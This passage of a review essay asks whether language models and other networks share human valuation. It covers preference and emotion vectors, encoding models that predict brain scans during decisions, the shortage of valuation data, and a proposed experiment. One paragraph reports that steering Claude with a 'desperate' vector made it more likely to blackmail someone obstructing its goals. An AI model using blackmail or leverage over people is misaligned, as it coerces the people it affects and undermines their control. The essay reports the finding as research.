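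He allows that the axis could represent the value of continuing with the current approach, with the model backtracking when this value falls too low. This interpretation would involve a choice between two options and would fit Jiang and colleagues' results, but it wouldn't identify the goal the model pursues by continuing.

### Emotion vectors

In 2026 Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Williams describes the study, they had the model read short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they took the model's average activations on that emotion's stories and subtracted its average on the other emotions' stories. The resulting vectors varied most along a direction that correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

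The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation and not just to emotional words. The researchers wrote prompts in which someone had taken Tylenol for back pain. As they increased the dose from safe to dangerous, the model's activations shifted along the pleasantness direction. Steering with the vectors can also affect behaviour. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals. But adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail less likely, so pleasantness alone did not explain the effect.

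Williams points out that Sofroniew and colleagues steered only along the vectors for particular emotions, not along the main pleasantness direction. It is therefore unknown whether that direction makes the model seek more of some things and less of others. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotions in animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors change its output without reorganising these.

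Williams also objects that the model uses the same vectors for the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story, so the vectors may be closer to beliefs about what a character feels. He concedes that human brains probably also reuse some machinery for their own and other people's emotions, and that the difference between the two in a model could lie in how later processing uses the vectors.

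The table compares the six studies with the four requirements for a common-currency signal.

| Study | Covers unlike options | Grows with strength of preference | Changes when preferences change | Drives choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues | Yes, among text tasks | Yes | Yes, with prompts and personas | Yes in Gemma; no effect in a small test on Qwen |
| Lu and colleagues | Opinions, headlines and facts | Follows strength of support, but also truth | Unclear | Yes for judgements and for words with a positive or negative meaning |
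| Xu and colleagues | Mainly problems with a correct answer | Follows the chance of success instead | Unclear | Removal lowers accuracy; effect on preferences unclear |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, code and word games | Follows confidence instead | Somewhat, after training on preferred words | Affects persistence but not which option the model picks |
| Han and colleagues | Maze moves, mathematics and general knowledge | Follows success instead | Follows whichever emoji training rewarded | Affects confidence and backtracking; effect on choice between options unclear |
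| Sofroniew and colleagues | Many kinds of situation | Follows how good or bad a situation is | Unclear | Some emotions affect behaviour; pleasantness direction untested |

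## Predicting brain activity during decisions from network representations

Some language models contain signals that track preference, confidence or success, but the experiments that found them did not involve brains. To compare networks with brains directly, researchers scan people making decisions, give a network a description or video of the same decisions, and test whether the network's internal activity predicts the brain activity. They normally use an encoding model, the kind of regression that predicts activity in visual cortex well from networks trained on images.

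### Fitting an encoding model

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, their model of human choices, on brain scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They gave Centaur a transcript of each person's session and extracted its activations before each choice and after each piece of feedback. Then they estimated how strongly each region of the person's brain had responded to the same events.

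Blood flow lags several seconds behind neural activity. Binz and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a standard shape for the response to each event. In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) studied people playing video games. They instead gave the regression the network's activity from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier and let it learn how much weight to put on each delay.

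Both groups used a regression that penalises large weights, usually called ridge regression. If $y_t$ is a region's response at time $t$ and $x_t$ is the list of network features for that time, ridge regression finds the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - w \cdot x_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With one feature, the best weight is $\sum x_t y_t / (\sum x_t^2 + \lambda)$. If the numerator is 20 and $\sum x_t^2$ is 40, the weight is 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 0 and 0.25 when $\lambda$ is 40.

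The penalty is necessary because there are often more features than time points. Each layer of the main networks in the video game study has 3,584 activations. With four delays, that makes 14,336 features, but five runs of scanning provide only 1,365 time points. Without a penalty, the regression could fit those time points perfectly, including the noise, and then predict new ones badly.

Researchers therefore score the predictions on runs (continuous stretches of scanning) that they left out of the fitting. Binz and colleagues fitted each regression on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third, while Oota and colleagues left out each of six runs in turn. Leaving out whole runs is important because neighbouring time points in a scan resemble each other and would be easy to predict from one another. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

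A low score may mean that the network is a poor match or that the scan is noisy. To tell these apart, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach, and divide the network's score by it. In vision experiments, they can estimate the ceiling by showing each photograph more than once. If a voxel's responses to the first and second showings correlate at 0.36, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the responses to a single showing at $\sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$. A network that scores 0.3 reaches half the ceiling, so it explains a quarter of the explainable variance.

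Decisions are harder to repeat, because a player who has already found the treasure knows more the second time. Neither Binz and colleagues nor Oota and colleagues divide their brain scores by a noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much better a perfect model would have done. Even where researchers can estimate a ceiling, it may be too low. In two experiments, Centaur's predictions of people's choices exceeded the estimated ceiling, because Centaur used patterns across trials that were counted as noise in the estimate.

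### Comparing distances instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis compares the brain with the network without requiring a weight for every feature. The researcher measures how much the brain's response patterns differ between each pair of events, does the same for the network's activations, and correlates the two sets of differences. Suppose the events are a large win, a small win and a loss. If the two wins produce similar patterns in both the brain and the network, and the loss produces a very different pattern in both, the correlation will be high.

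In the basic version, every feature counts equally. If two options differ by one unit on a feature that represents value and by one unit on each of 99 visual features, value accounts for only 1% of the squared distance between them. An encoding model could put nearly all its weight on the value feature, so it is better at finding a small value signal. But it may also find a value signal that the network hardly uses.

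Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare training objectives in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. They scanned 102 adults who were learning an artificial language by judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding out after each answer whether they were right. They also trained small language models of the same design on the language. One learned to predict the next token, one to judge grammaticality from corrections, and one to do both. A fourth model, a control, learned from reward signals.

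Although the people were learning from feedback, the next-token model explained the most brain activity that the other models left unexplained. The feedback model was more useful for predicting who would do well on new sentences a week later. Reward signals did not explain a significant share of either the brain activity or the later performance. The network that best matched the brain activity had never received the kind of feedback the people were learning from, which is a good reason not to infer a shared objective from a good fit.

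### Centaur in the two-step task

Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama, the language model Binz and colleagues built it from, at every layer tested. Its best correlation, averaged over brain regions, was about 0.37, so it explained roughly 14% of the variance. The variables of a conventional cognitive model did much worse. Fine-tuning on human choices also slightly improved predictions of brain activity in five people who were just reading sentences, but the improvement was not significant at any single layer.

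The regression seems to have pooled choices and feedback. If so, features that merely distinguished a choice from feedback would predict some brain activity, because people see and do different things at those moments. This would raise both Centaur's and Llama's scores, so the difference between them is more informative than the 0.37.

The significance tests may also make that difference look too certain, because measurements from the same brain are not independent. The tests used 11,374 measurements, or 121 for each of the 94 people, presumably one per brain region.

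The preprint of the study, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), also reports results for particular brain regions. Centaur outperformed both Llama and the cognitive model in the nucleus accumbens, where the original study of these scans had found a response to reward prediction errors, and in the medial prefrontal cortex. Both regions are good places to look for shared valuation. But Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to make their choices. Binz and colleagues suggest that this result may reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

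This explanation seems right. Centaur learned from ten million human choices which key a person is likely to press next, so its activations just before a choice contain a forecast of the key press. The person's motor cortex is preparing that key press, so the two share information about the movement rather than a motive.

The accumbens result could have a similar explanation. The transcript given to Centaur records whether the player found treasure, and the accumbens responds to treasure, so any features that distinguish treasure from no treasure will predict some of its activity. This can't explain Centaur's lead over Llama, which was given the same transcript. But Centaur is better at predicting choices, so it may have a better estimate of what the player expected and therefore of how surprising the outcome was. In that case Centaur would be tracking the player's prediction errors without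 having any of its own, as a good imitator of the thirsty agent would track the agent's thirst.

Da Pelo and colleagues object that the gap between Centaur and Llama shrinks in deeper layers, where they expect more abstract representations. This objection is not decisive, because Centaur stayed ahead throughout and the layers nearest the output may do more to select the next word than to represent abstractions. Their warning about the ascription fallacy is stronger, because it applies to predictions of brain activity as much as to predictions of choices.

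They also tried to show that high correlations are easy to obtain. They gave ordinary language models an example of the activity in 14 brain regions and had them write down a predicted value for each region at every decision in the two-step task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions correlated with the human data at 0.93, Llama 4 Maverick's at 0.92 and GPT-5.1's at 0.86.

These figures are not comparable with Centaur's 0.37, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. They measure how well a model captures which regions are usually more active than others, whereas Centaur's score measures how well it predicts when a given region will be more active than usual. Suppose three regions respond at 3, 2 and 1 on one trial and at 3.2, 1.9 and 0.8 on the next. A model that predicts "3, 2, 1" every time has a correlation above 0.99 on both trials but predicts none of the change between them. The experiment is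 a good reason to be cautious about correlations across regions, but it doesn't undermine Centaur's result.

### Brains and networks playing video games

In a 2023 study, Momchil Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 people playing six Atari-style video games and compared the scans with two artificial players, EMPA and DDQN. EMPA builds an explicit theory of each game, including what happens when objects touch, and uses it to plan. DDQN is a neural network that learns from reward which actions to take, without building such a theory. According to Oota and colleagues' summary of the study, EMPA's representations predicted activity in the prefrontal cortex better than DDQN's did. On this evidence, learning from reward was not enough to make a network resemble the players' brains.

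Oota and colleagues analysed the same recordings with newer networks. These were vision-language models, which take in images and text, and action models, which are similar networks trained further to operate software. For every two seconds of play, the researchers gave each network four frames of the game and recorded its activations. In some conditions they prompted the network for its next action or for a step-by-step analysis of the game.

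| Source of the features | Average correlation across the cortex |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model, with prompt | 0.047 |
| Action model, with prompt | 0.045 |
| Vision-language model, no prompt | 0.029 |
| Action model, no prompt | 0.027 |
| Vision-language model, no prompt, reduced to eight features | 0.021 |
| Action model, no prompt, reduced to eight features | 0.020 |
| EMPA (eight features) | 0.013 |
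| DDQN | 0.005 |

These correlations are tiny. Even 0.047 corresponds to only about 0.2% of the variance, although the average includes parts of the cortex that have little to do with playing games. After the researchers corrected for the similarity of neighbouring time points, the newer networks' correlations were still significantly higher than EMPA's, but only by 0.006 to 0.011.

The comparison with DDQN is also of limited use because Oota and colleagues describe extracting DDQN's actions, not the activity of its internal units. DDQN's score of 0.005 is therefore no evidence about whether a network trained on reward represents a game the way a player's brain does.

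Some of the newer networks' success may come from recognising which game was being played. Each game was played in three blocks, so the runs used for fitting would normally include the games in the held-out run. It is also unclear how closely the features followed the action, because Oota and colleagues mostly describe features that change every two seconds but treat them as constant within a level in one analysis of players' actions. Constant features could not track a player's decisions during a level, though they could still identify the level.

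Prompts improved the fit about 2 to 2.5 times as much in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions as in early visual cortex. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the network's answer, so the prompted features reflect what the network had just written about threats and possible moves. Scrambled text and questions about colours or the positions of objects generally gave weaker results.

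Other prompts affected the two networks differently. With a question about hazards and objectives, which comes closest to asking about goals, the correlation was about 0.040 for the vision-language model and 0.029 for the action model. When the prompt asked only for a movement key, the correlations were 0.029 and 0.055. Oota and colleagues therefore don't claim that any prompt isolates one kind of information.

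The networks' moves matched the players' between 18% and 36% of the time, depending on the game and the network, while guessing would have matched 20% or 25% of the time. A network can therefore predict a player's brain activity better than EMPA does without reliably choosing the same moves as the player.

Part of the fit may come from the players' movements, as with Centaur. Tomov and colleagues included button presses as separate predictors, but Oota and colleagues did not. One of the largest gains from prompting the action model was in the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements.

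Oota and colleagues report separate results for 11 regions, none of which is a reward region. They projected the scans onto the surface of the cortex, which leaves out the ventral striatum. The surface includes the vmPFC and parts of the OFC, but they give no separate figures for either. The study therefore can't show whether the networks' features match the players' valuations.

### Few studies of reward regions

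Few studies seem to use a network's learned features to predict activity in the vmPFC, OFC or ventral striatum while people make choices. Centaur's results for the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex are the clearest example. Brochard and colleagues compared small choice networks with scans of the OFC, but could not use the scans to distinguish between the networks' adapting and fixed versions.

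Other studies come close to this comparison but don't make it. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* relates activity in the prefrontal cortex and striatum to the variables of standard learning models, not to a network's features. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used groups of language-model features to predict cortical activity during language comprehension. For decision-making, they used only behaviour.

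*Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) works in the opposite direction, using brain activity to predict which action an optimal policy would take. The predictions used prefrontal activity related to reward prediction errors in 84 people. They were right 63% of the time for people who behaved much like the policy and 53% for the others. This difference is hard to interpret because someone who follows the policy usually takes the action it recommends. A method that detected only the person's own action would therefore also seem to detect the policy's, most accurately in the people who followed it.

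### What else changes with value

The same difficulty affects most attempts to find value in the brain. Suppose someone chooses between £9 and £2. The better option is worth a lot to her, and she looks at it longer, decides quickly, feels sure and presses its button. If she chooses between £5 and £4, the better option is worth less, and she is slower and less sure. A region that responded only to confidence would therefore seem to track the value of the option she chose.

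An experimenter can separate these possibilities by choosing the trials carefully:

| What a region may follow instead of value | Trials that separate the two |
|---|---|
| Confidence | £9 against £8, and £3 against £2: equally close, but worth different amounts |
| Attention to anything important | The chance to win £9 and the risk of losing £9: both matter, but in opposite ways |
| Response time | Decisions that take equally long over options of different value |
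| The choice or the key press | The same option on the left and on the right, sometimes chosen and sometimes not |

Response time is a particular problem for fMRI, because the blood-flow signal adds up activity over several seconds. A region that is equally active throughout every decision produces a larger signal for a two-second decision than a one-second one. Frömer and colleagues found that timing can also create artefacts in EEG.

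A large feature set makes a misleading match between network and brain more likely, because some combination of thousands of features will usually track the key press, the picture on the screen or the time since the session began. The network can then predict activity in any region that responds to one of these, even if it does nothing like what the region does.

A more basic problem is that a good encoding score in a reward region doesn't show that the network and the person favour the same things. Suppose a network only sorts photographs, and a hungry person looks at pictures of cake and cabbage in a scanner. The network's features distinguish the two foods, so a regression fitted to her scans can link cake to high activity in the accumbens and predict her responses to new pictures of cake. But the preference for cake is in the person and the regression weights, not in the network. The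 same features would work equally well for someone who prefers cabbage, with the weights reversed.

### Network features against a single number

Variance partitioning can show whether network features predict anything that a simpler measure misses. The researcher fits one regression with the network's features, one with the option's subjective value, estimated from the person's choices, and one with both. If $R^2$ is the share of variance that a regression explains in held-out runs, then

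$$\begin{aligned}
\text{network only} &= R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{value}} \\
\text{value only} &= R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{network}} \\
\text{shared} &= R^2_{\text{network}} + R^2_{\text{value}} - R^2_{\text{both}}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose an experiment gives these results:

| Region | $R^2$, value | $R^2$, network | $R^2$, both | Network only | Value only | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
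| vmPFC | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Left motor cortex | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.02 |

The network's thousands of features explain 9% of the variance in the vmPFC on their own, but adding them to a single number, the person's subjective value, doesn't improve the prediction. Subjective value already captures whatever the network and the vmPFC have in common here.

In the motor cortex, adding the network's features to the value regression raises $R^2$ by 13 percentage points, probably because the features predict the key press. The researcher can check this by adding the key press to both regressions. If $R^2$ is then 0.14 without the network's features and 0.15 with them, the features explain only one percentage point of variance beyond what value and the key press explain.

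Even if the network did improve the prediction of vmPFC activity, it might be representing only value. Researchers have to estimate subjective value by fitting a formula to choices, and the formula may be wrong. A network that predicts choices better than the formula may just have a better estimate of what each option is worth to the person. This could also explain why Centaur outperformed the cognitive model in the accumbens.

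Oota and colleagues compared the features from their action prompt with those from their reasoning prompt. In the vision-language model, 12.4% of the explained variance was unique to the action prompt, 9.5% was unique to the reasoning prompt, and the two shared the rest. In the action model, the unique shares were 25.6% for the action prompt and −8.2% for the reasoning prompt. The negative share means that adding the reasoning features to the action features made predictions slightly worse, which can happen because useless features can hurt predictions on new data.

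Oota and colleagues conclude that training on actions reorganised the network's representations, but their figures are puzzling. The parts for the vision-language model add up to an $R^2$ of 0.045, but a correlation of 0.047 corresponds to an $R^2$ of only about 0.002. They may have divided up correlations instead of variance.

### What a convincing match would look like

To keep the regression from learning a person's preferences from the scans, a researcher would have to take the network's valuation of each task from the network itself, before looking at any scans. The preference direction in Gemma could supply this valuation, and steering has shown that the direction influences which task Gemma chooses. People in a scanner could choose among the same tasks. The regression would then need only one weight, the same for every task, so it couldn't learn which tasks a person likes.

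If the network and the person have similar preferences, the network's number should largely overlap with the person's own subjective value, so it would not count against the network if its number predicted nothing beyond that value. The network's number should explain much of the vmPFC or ventral striatum activity that the person's value explains, and a good share of what the noise ceiling allows. It should still predict that activity after the researcher accounts for the choice, response time, confidence, attention and what was on the screen. It should also predict the activity better than a number from an untrained network or from one that only summarises the text.

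Even then, the network might only have learned from its training text what people tend to like. The evidence would be stronger if the prediction still held after the value of an option changed. Suppose a researcher fits the single weight while a person is thirsty and then lets her drink as much juice as she wants. Her ventral striatum should respond less to an offer of juice. If the network shares her motivation, some change in its state should lower its value for juice too, and the old weight should predict her weaker response without refitting. If the network's value for juice stayed high while her response fell, the earlier match would have come from something other than a shared motive, such as knowledge that people like juice.

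## The data that are missing and an experiment that would supply them

To test whether a network shares a person's motivation, a researcher needs recordings of that person choosing among many options, before and after some of them lose their value. No public dataset seems to contain all of this. Researchers who compare networks with the visual cortex have far more data.

### How large the shortage is

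According to *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset each spent 30 to 40 sessions in the scanner. Each picture stayed on the screen for three seconds, with a one-second gap before the next. Four of the eight completed every trial, according to *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*.

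Language researchers have long recordings too. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes two of the largest public datasets. In one, six people read and heard the same 11 stories. In the other, eight people spent about 40 minutes reading a chapter of Harry Potter. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) mention in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that the Courtois NeuroMod project scanned people watching about 50 hours of the television series *Friends*.

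The best-known open scans of valuation come from the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS). Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues (2019) released them in *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, and Brochard's group later used them to study loss aversion. Each person spent about half an hour on the gambles, which were all for money.

Two larger collections contain rewards but hardly any preferences. In the Human Connectome Project's gambling task, described in *Anatomical and functional organization of the human substantia nigra and its connections*, people guess whether a hidden card is above or below five. They win $1 for a right guess and lose $0.50 for a wrong one. Both guesses offer the same prizes, so a person's choice doesn't show what they want. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that pools its recordings, has measured single neurons across the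 mouse brain. Its mice turn a wheel to report where a pattern appeared and get a drink if they are right, so they aren't choosing between goods either.

The newest open dataset comes closer. In *An Open Dataset of Human Electroencephalographic and Behavioural Responses to Food Images*, Chae, Grootswagers and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG while people looked at foods and judged whether each was healthy, whether it was tasty and whether they would like to eat it. The same people chose between pairs of foods about a week later, but without EEG, so researchers can't match a choice to the brain activity just before it. People's tastes may also have changed in between. Each food appeared only three times during the recording, so Chae and colleagues advise against analysing foods one by one.

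| Recording | Participants | Amount per participant | Options or stimuli | Could a language model do the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Scenes Dataset (fMRI) | 8 people | 22,000–30,000 trials | 9,000–10,000 photographs | Yes, if it accepts images |
| Story reading and listening (fMRI) | 6 people | 4,028 scans for reading, 4,028 for listening | 11 stories | Yes |
| NARPS (fMRI) | 108 people | 256 choices | Gambles with gains and losses of $5 to $40 | Yes, but without real money |
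| Human Connectome Project gambling task (fMRI) | Over 1,000 people | 64 guesses | One card game | Yes, but the guesses reveal no preference |
| Cross and colleagues (fMRI) | 14 people | 930 choices | 40 snacks and household goods, and pairs of them | Yes, but it can't use the goods |
| Chae and colleagues (EEG) | 117 people | 360 judgements | 120 foods | Yes, if it accepts images, but it can't eat |
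| International Brain Laboratory (single neurons) | 139 mice | Hundreds of trials per session | One kind of drink | Only the visual judgement |

Each participant who completed the Natural Scenes Dataset experiment supplied about 32 times as many trials as a participant in Cross and colleagues' study, and 117 times as many as a participant in NARPS.

### What the benchmarks score

Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well they match brain recordings and behaviour. It began with object recognition and later added language. *Model Connectomes* (2025), for example, used it to compare how improbable each word of a story was under a network's predictions with how long 179 people took to read it. The Algonauts challenge, a recurring competition to predict brain scans, has moved from still images to films. Neither scores a network on what it values or whether it pursues a goal.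 Benchmarks of models' choices, such as Mikaelson and colleagues' test of risk-taking, contain no brain recordings.

A valuation benchmark modelled on existing vision benchmarks would probably share their weaknesses. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision networks with brain scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. Networks with very different designs and training objectives scored about the same. On a regression-based measure, the best networks predicted a person's scans at least as well as other people's scans did, so the measure could hardly separate them. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on Brain-Score's visual tests had barely changed in six years.

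Höfling and colleagues suggest also checking how a network's match varies across brain regions. Suppose one person's vmPFC activity predicts activity in another person's vmPFC, ventral striatum and motor cortex with correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A network layer that predicts all three at 0.5 matches the vmPFC just as well, but has the wrong pattern across regions. In the visual cortex, these patterns were very similar across people, and even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. In a study of choice, the same check could identify a network that matches valuation regions only because it predicts the key press.

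Researchers would have to adapt the check by lining up the options according to how much each person values them, because two people with opposite tastes should respond differently to the same dish.

### Why recordings of value are scarce

In vision and language research, averaging over people reduces noise. *Model Connectomes*, for example, tests networks on brain responses to 1,000 sentences, averaged over five readers. In a valuation study, averaging brain responses can hide opposite preferences, just as averaging choices can. If olives raise vmPFC activity by one unit in someone who loves them and lower it by one unit in someone who hates them, the average response is zero, so a test against the average would not show that a network had predicted both people's responses perfectly.

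For the same reason, one person's data are a poor substitute for another's. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) reports that training speech models on several people's scans cut the data needed from a new person to a fifth. Other people's scans might similarly show how brains respond to things people value, but not which things a new person values.

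A person may want a sandwich less after lunch than before it, even though she sees the same dog in a photograph both times. Cross and colleagues asked people not to eat for four hours before each session, and collected new bids on each of the three days. Mineault and colleagues add that what people find rewarding also changes over a lifetime. Averaging responses to an option repeated over several months, as one can with photographs, could therefore mix several different values.

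Real rewards also limit what an experiment can test. Cross and colleagues drew one trial at random and carried it out, so they had to stock everything on offer, which rules out holidays and careers. Each person made 690 bids and 930 choices, so each trial had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of counting. A mistake that would cost $1 if it counted therefore cost about 0.06 cents on average, and adding trials would weaken the incentive further. Some people can't take part for real stakes. *Loss, gain and choice difficulty in gambling patients* used only hypothetical gambles with its patients, for ethical reasons.

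Making a choice also takes longer than looking at a picture. A trial lasted up to about ten seconds in Cross and colleagues' study, and about 15 seconds in *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, in which people considered dishes from a restaurant menu.

Combining many small studies is also difficult, because researchers need each study's pictures to show to a network. Yeung (2026), in *Reporting practices and sourcing of food images in fMRI research*, surveyed 490 papers and found that about 54% gave no source for their food pictures.

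### Weak signals near the OFC

fMRI needs a nearly uniform magnetic field. The OFC lies just above air-filled sinuses, and air and tissue affect the field differently, so the field there varies over a few millimetres. Signals from different parts of a voxel fall out of step and partly cancel before the scanner reads them. The share that remains is roughly

$$e^{-TE/T_2^*}$$

where $TE$ is the delay before the reading and $T_2^*$ is a time constant that is shorter where the field is less uniform. Cross and colleagues used a delay of 30 milliseconds for most of their participants. If $T_2^*$ is 45 milliseconds in most of the cortex and 15 in a bad patch of the OFC, 51% of the signal remains in the first and 14% in the second.

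Reading the signal after 20 milliseconds would leave 26% of the signal in the bad patch, but it would make the scan less sensitive to blood oxygen elsewhere. Smaller voxels also help, because the field varies less within each one. Cross and colleagues used 1.5 mm voxels in three people, which meant leaving out parts of the motor and parietal cortex. A stronger magnet, such as the one that produced the Natural Scenes Dataset, makes the cancellation worse.

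Electrodes inside the brain avoid the problem. Surgeons implant them in some people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and a few of these patients have electrodes in the OFC.

### The proposal to train models on brain data

The lack of valuation data also limits a plan to train AI on such data. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training foundation models (large general-purpose networks such as language models) partly on human brain data. He sorts the models' weaknesses into four levels: perception, valuation, execution (reasoning and planning) and integration (forming coherent concepts). For valuation, he suggests recording from the ventral striatum, vmPFC, OFC, amygdala and insula, and rates the amount of available research as low.

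To the usual post-training reward for answers that people rate highly, Donoso would add a signal from the raters' brains. The quantity to maximise, on average over prompts $x$ and answers $y$, would be

$$r(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is a score based on people's stated preferences, and $B$ is the brain signal. The last term penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the new and earlier versions give to the answer. The developer sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

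Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the penalty is negligible. An answer with a rating of 0.7 and a brain signal of 0.2 scores 0.8, while one with a rating of 0.6 and a brain signal of 0.6 scores 0.9. Training would favour the second answer, although people rated it lower. Researchers could not scan people reading every answer, so another network might have to predict $B$ for new answers.

Donoso (2026), in *Human brain data*, acknowledges that foundation-model developers do not yet train this way. The closest precedents are smaller, such as experiments that used EEG signals of reward and error to guide robots. He estimates that two public platforms hold roughly 300 terabytes of brain data, compared with about 2,000 terabytes of text on the indexed web, but warns that a byte of brain data is not equivalent to a byte of text. Presumably, only a small part of the brain data comes from people choosing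 things they want.

Donoso accepts Mineault and colleagues' earlier condition that brain data are worth collecting only if they contain something behaviour can't reveal, or if they provide more information for the money. This condition is hard to meet because asking someone which of two answers she prefers costs very little. Mineault and colleagues also think standard reward tasks, such as two-armed bandits, are poorly suited to learning what people find rewarding for its own sake. They recommend at least tens of hours of recording per person.

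The most relevant trial so far is *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned three small language models on scans of people making moral judgements, on written moral judgements, or on both. The models' match to the scans did not improve significantly. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data, which is plausible, so the result doesn't show that this approach can't work.

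The signal would still be ambiguous with a larger dataset. Activity in the vmPFC might rise because an answer is correct, because it is flattering or because it is easy to read, and training on that activity would reward all three. The training would also spoil a later test of convergence, because a good match between the model and people's valuation signals would no longer be evidence that the model came to share their motives in some other way.

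### A combined experiment

The proposed design is new but mostly reuses existing methods. Twelve people would each spend ten sessions in a scanner. Several language models, each with one fixed persona, would get the same options in the same words. The models need open weights so that researchers can probe and steer them.

The experiment would use 300 options. Of these, 240 would be short tasks that both people and models can do, drawn from 12 types such as proofreading, solving riddles and writing stories. The other 60 would be snacks, which only people can eat. A model's agreement with people about the snacks would show how well it can match their preferences using only its knowledge of human tastes.

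1. Outside the scanner, each person rates the options, bids for them and makes about 2,600 choices between pairs. The bids are in lines of a dull copying job, under the auction rules that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised. The models do the same. For each chooser, the copying job should be one that it almost never picks.
2. In the scanner, the person sees one option for three seconds, then the alternative, and only then which button stands for which. Chae and colleagues used a similar delay to stop people preparing a movement early. After the session, the experimenter draws one choice at random and the person has to carry it out, with a button for stopping early. Models carry out some of their choices too, with the same way to stop.
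3. Halfway through each session, the experimenter devalues one type of option. The person might eat crisps until she wants no more, or solve riddles until she would rather do something else. A model would solve riddles for as many rounds. In other sessions, people and models learn that nobody will read the finished work.
4. Some of the later choices are between unfamiliar symbols, which people and models have already learned to associate with types of option. They get no feedback on these choices, so choosing well requires linking each symbol to what its outcome is worth now.
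5. The researchers fit a scale to each model's choices, train a probe on it and steer along the probe's direction. They record the model's value for every option, before and after each devaluation, without looking at the scans. They also remove the direction and repeat a devaluation, as a counterpart to the studies of monkeys with OFC damage.

Patients with electrodes in the OFC could do a shorter version of the second and third steps, and their recordings would supply some of the signal that fMRI loses.

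For comparison, the researchers would test an untrained network, a text encoder and an imitator fine-tuned on each person's choices from before the devaluations. In some blocks, people would judge which of two descriptions is longer instead of which option they prefer. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus* describes a similar control, in which people judged the same 61 foods by size and by how much they wanted to eat them. Activity that varies with the difficulty of both judgements is not specific to value.

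The differences between people, which make averaging useless, help here. If a model's value signal reflects the model's own preferences, it should predict scans better for people who share those preferences than for people who don't. If it predicts everyone's scans equally well, it more likely reflects what people in general like, or something about the wording.

The table shows what to expect from each possible reason for a match between a model and a person.

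| Reason for the match | After a new devaluation | Under another persona | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared motivation | The model's choices and value signal fall as the person's do | Most preferences remain | Choices, effort and stopping all change |
| Imitation of earlier choices | The model keeps choosing the devalued option | Depends on the training examples | Choices may change, but effort need not |
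| Knowledge of what people like | Its forecasts of people's choices change, but its own choices need not | The forecasts remain | The forecasts may change along with its own choices |
| Role-play | Choices change if the character would have had enough | Preferences change with the character | Choices change for every character |
| Shared topics or wording | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Choices do not change |

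The design includes more than one kind of devaluation because repetition may affect people and models differently. Repeated riddles might bore a person but not a model, though the model might still stop solving them once it learned that nobody wanted the answers.

### How many trials each person needs

The choices outside the scanner have to place 300 options on one scale. On Thurstone's scale, a choice between two options of similar value carries about 0.64 units of statistical information, so the standard error of an option's value is roughly $1/\sqrt{0.64\,m}$ after the option has appeared in $m$ choices. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, a standard error of 0.3 seems tolerable, and reaching it takes about 17.4 choices per option. Each choice involves two options, so the total is about $300 \times 17.4 / 2 \approx 2{,}600$ choices, which would take less than four hours at five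 seconds each.

The scans need more time. Suppose that raising an option's value by one standard deviation raises the vmPFC's response by 0.1 standard deviations of the noise in a single trial, and that devaluation lowers an option's value by two standard deviations. The response to devalued options should then fall by 0.2. People also get tired and hungry during a session, so the researcher has to subtract any change in the response to other options. This gives four groups of trials: devalued and other options, before and after. With $n$ trials in each group, the standard error of the result is $\sqrt{4/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the effect must be 2.8 times the standard error:

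$$0.2 = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}}, \qquad n = 784$$

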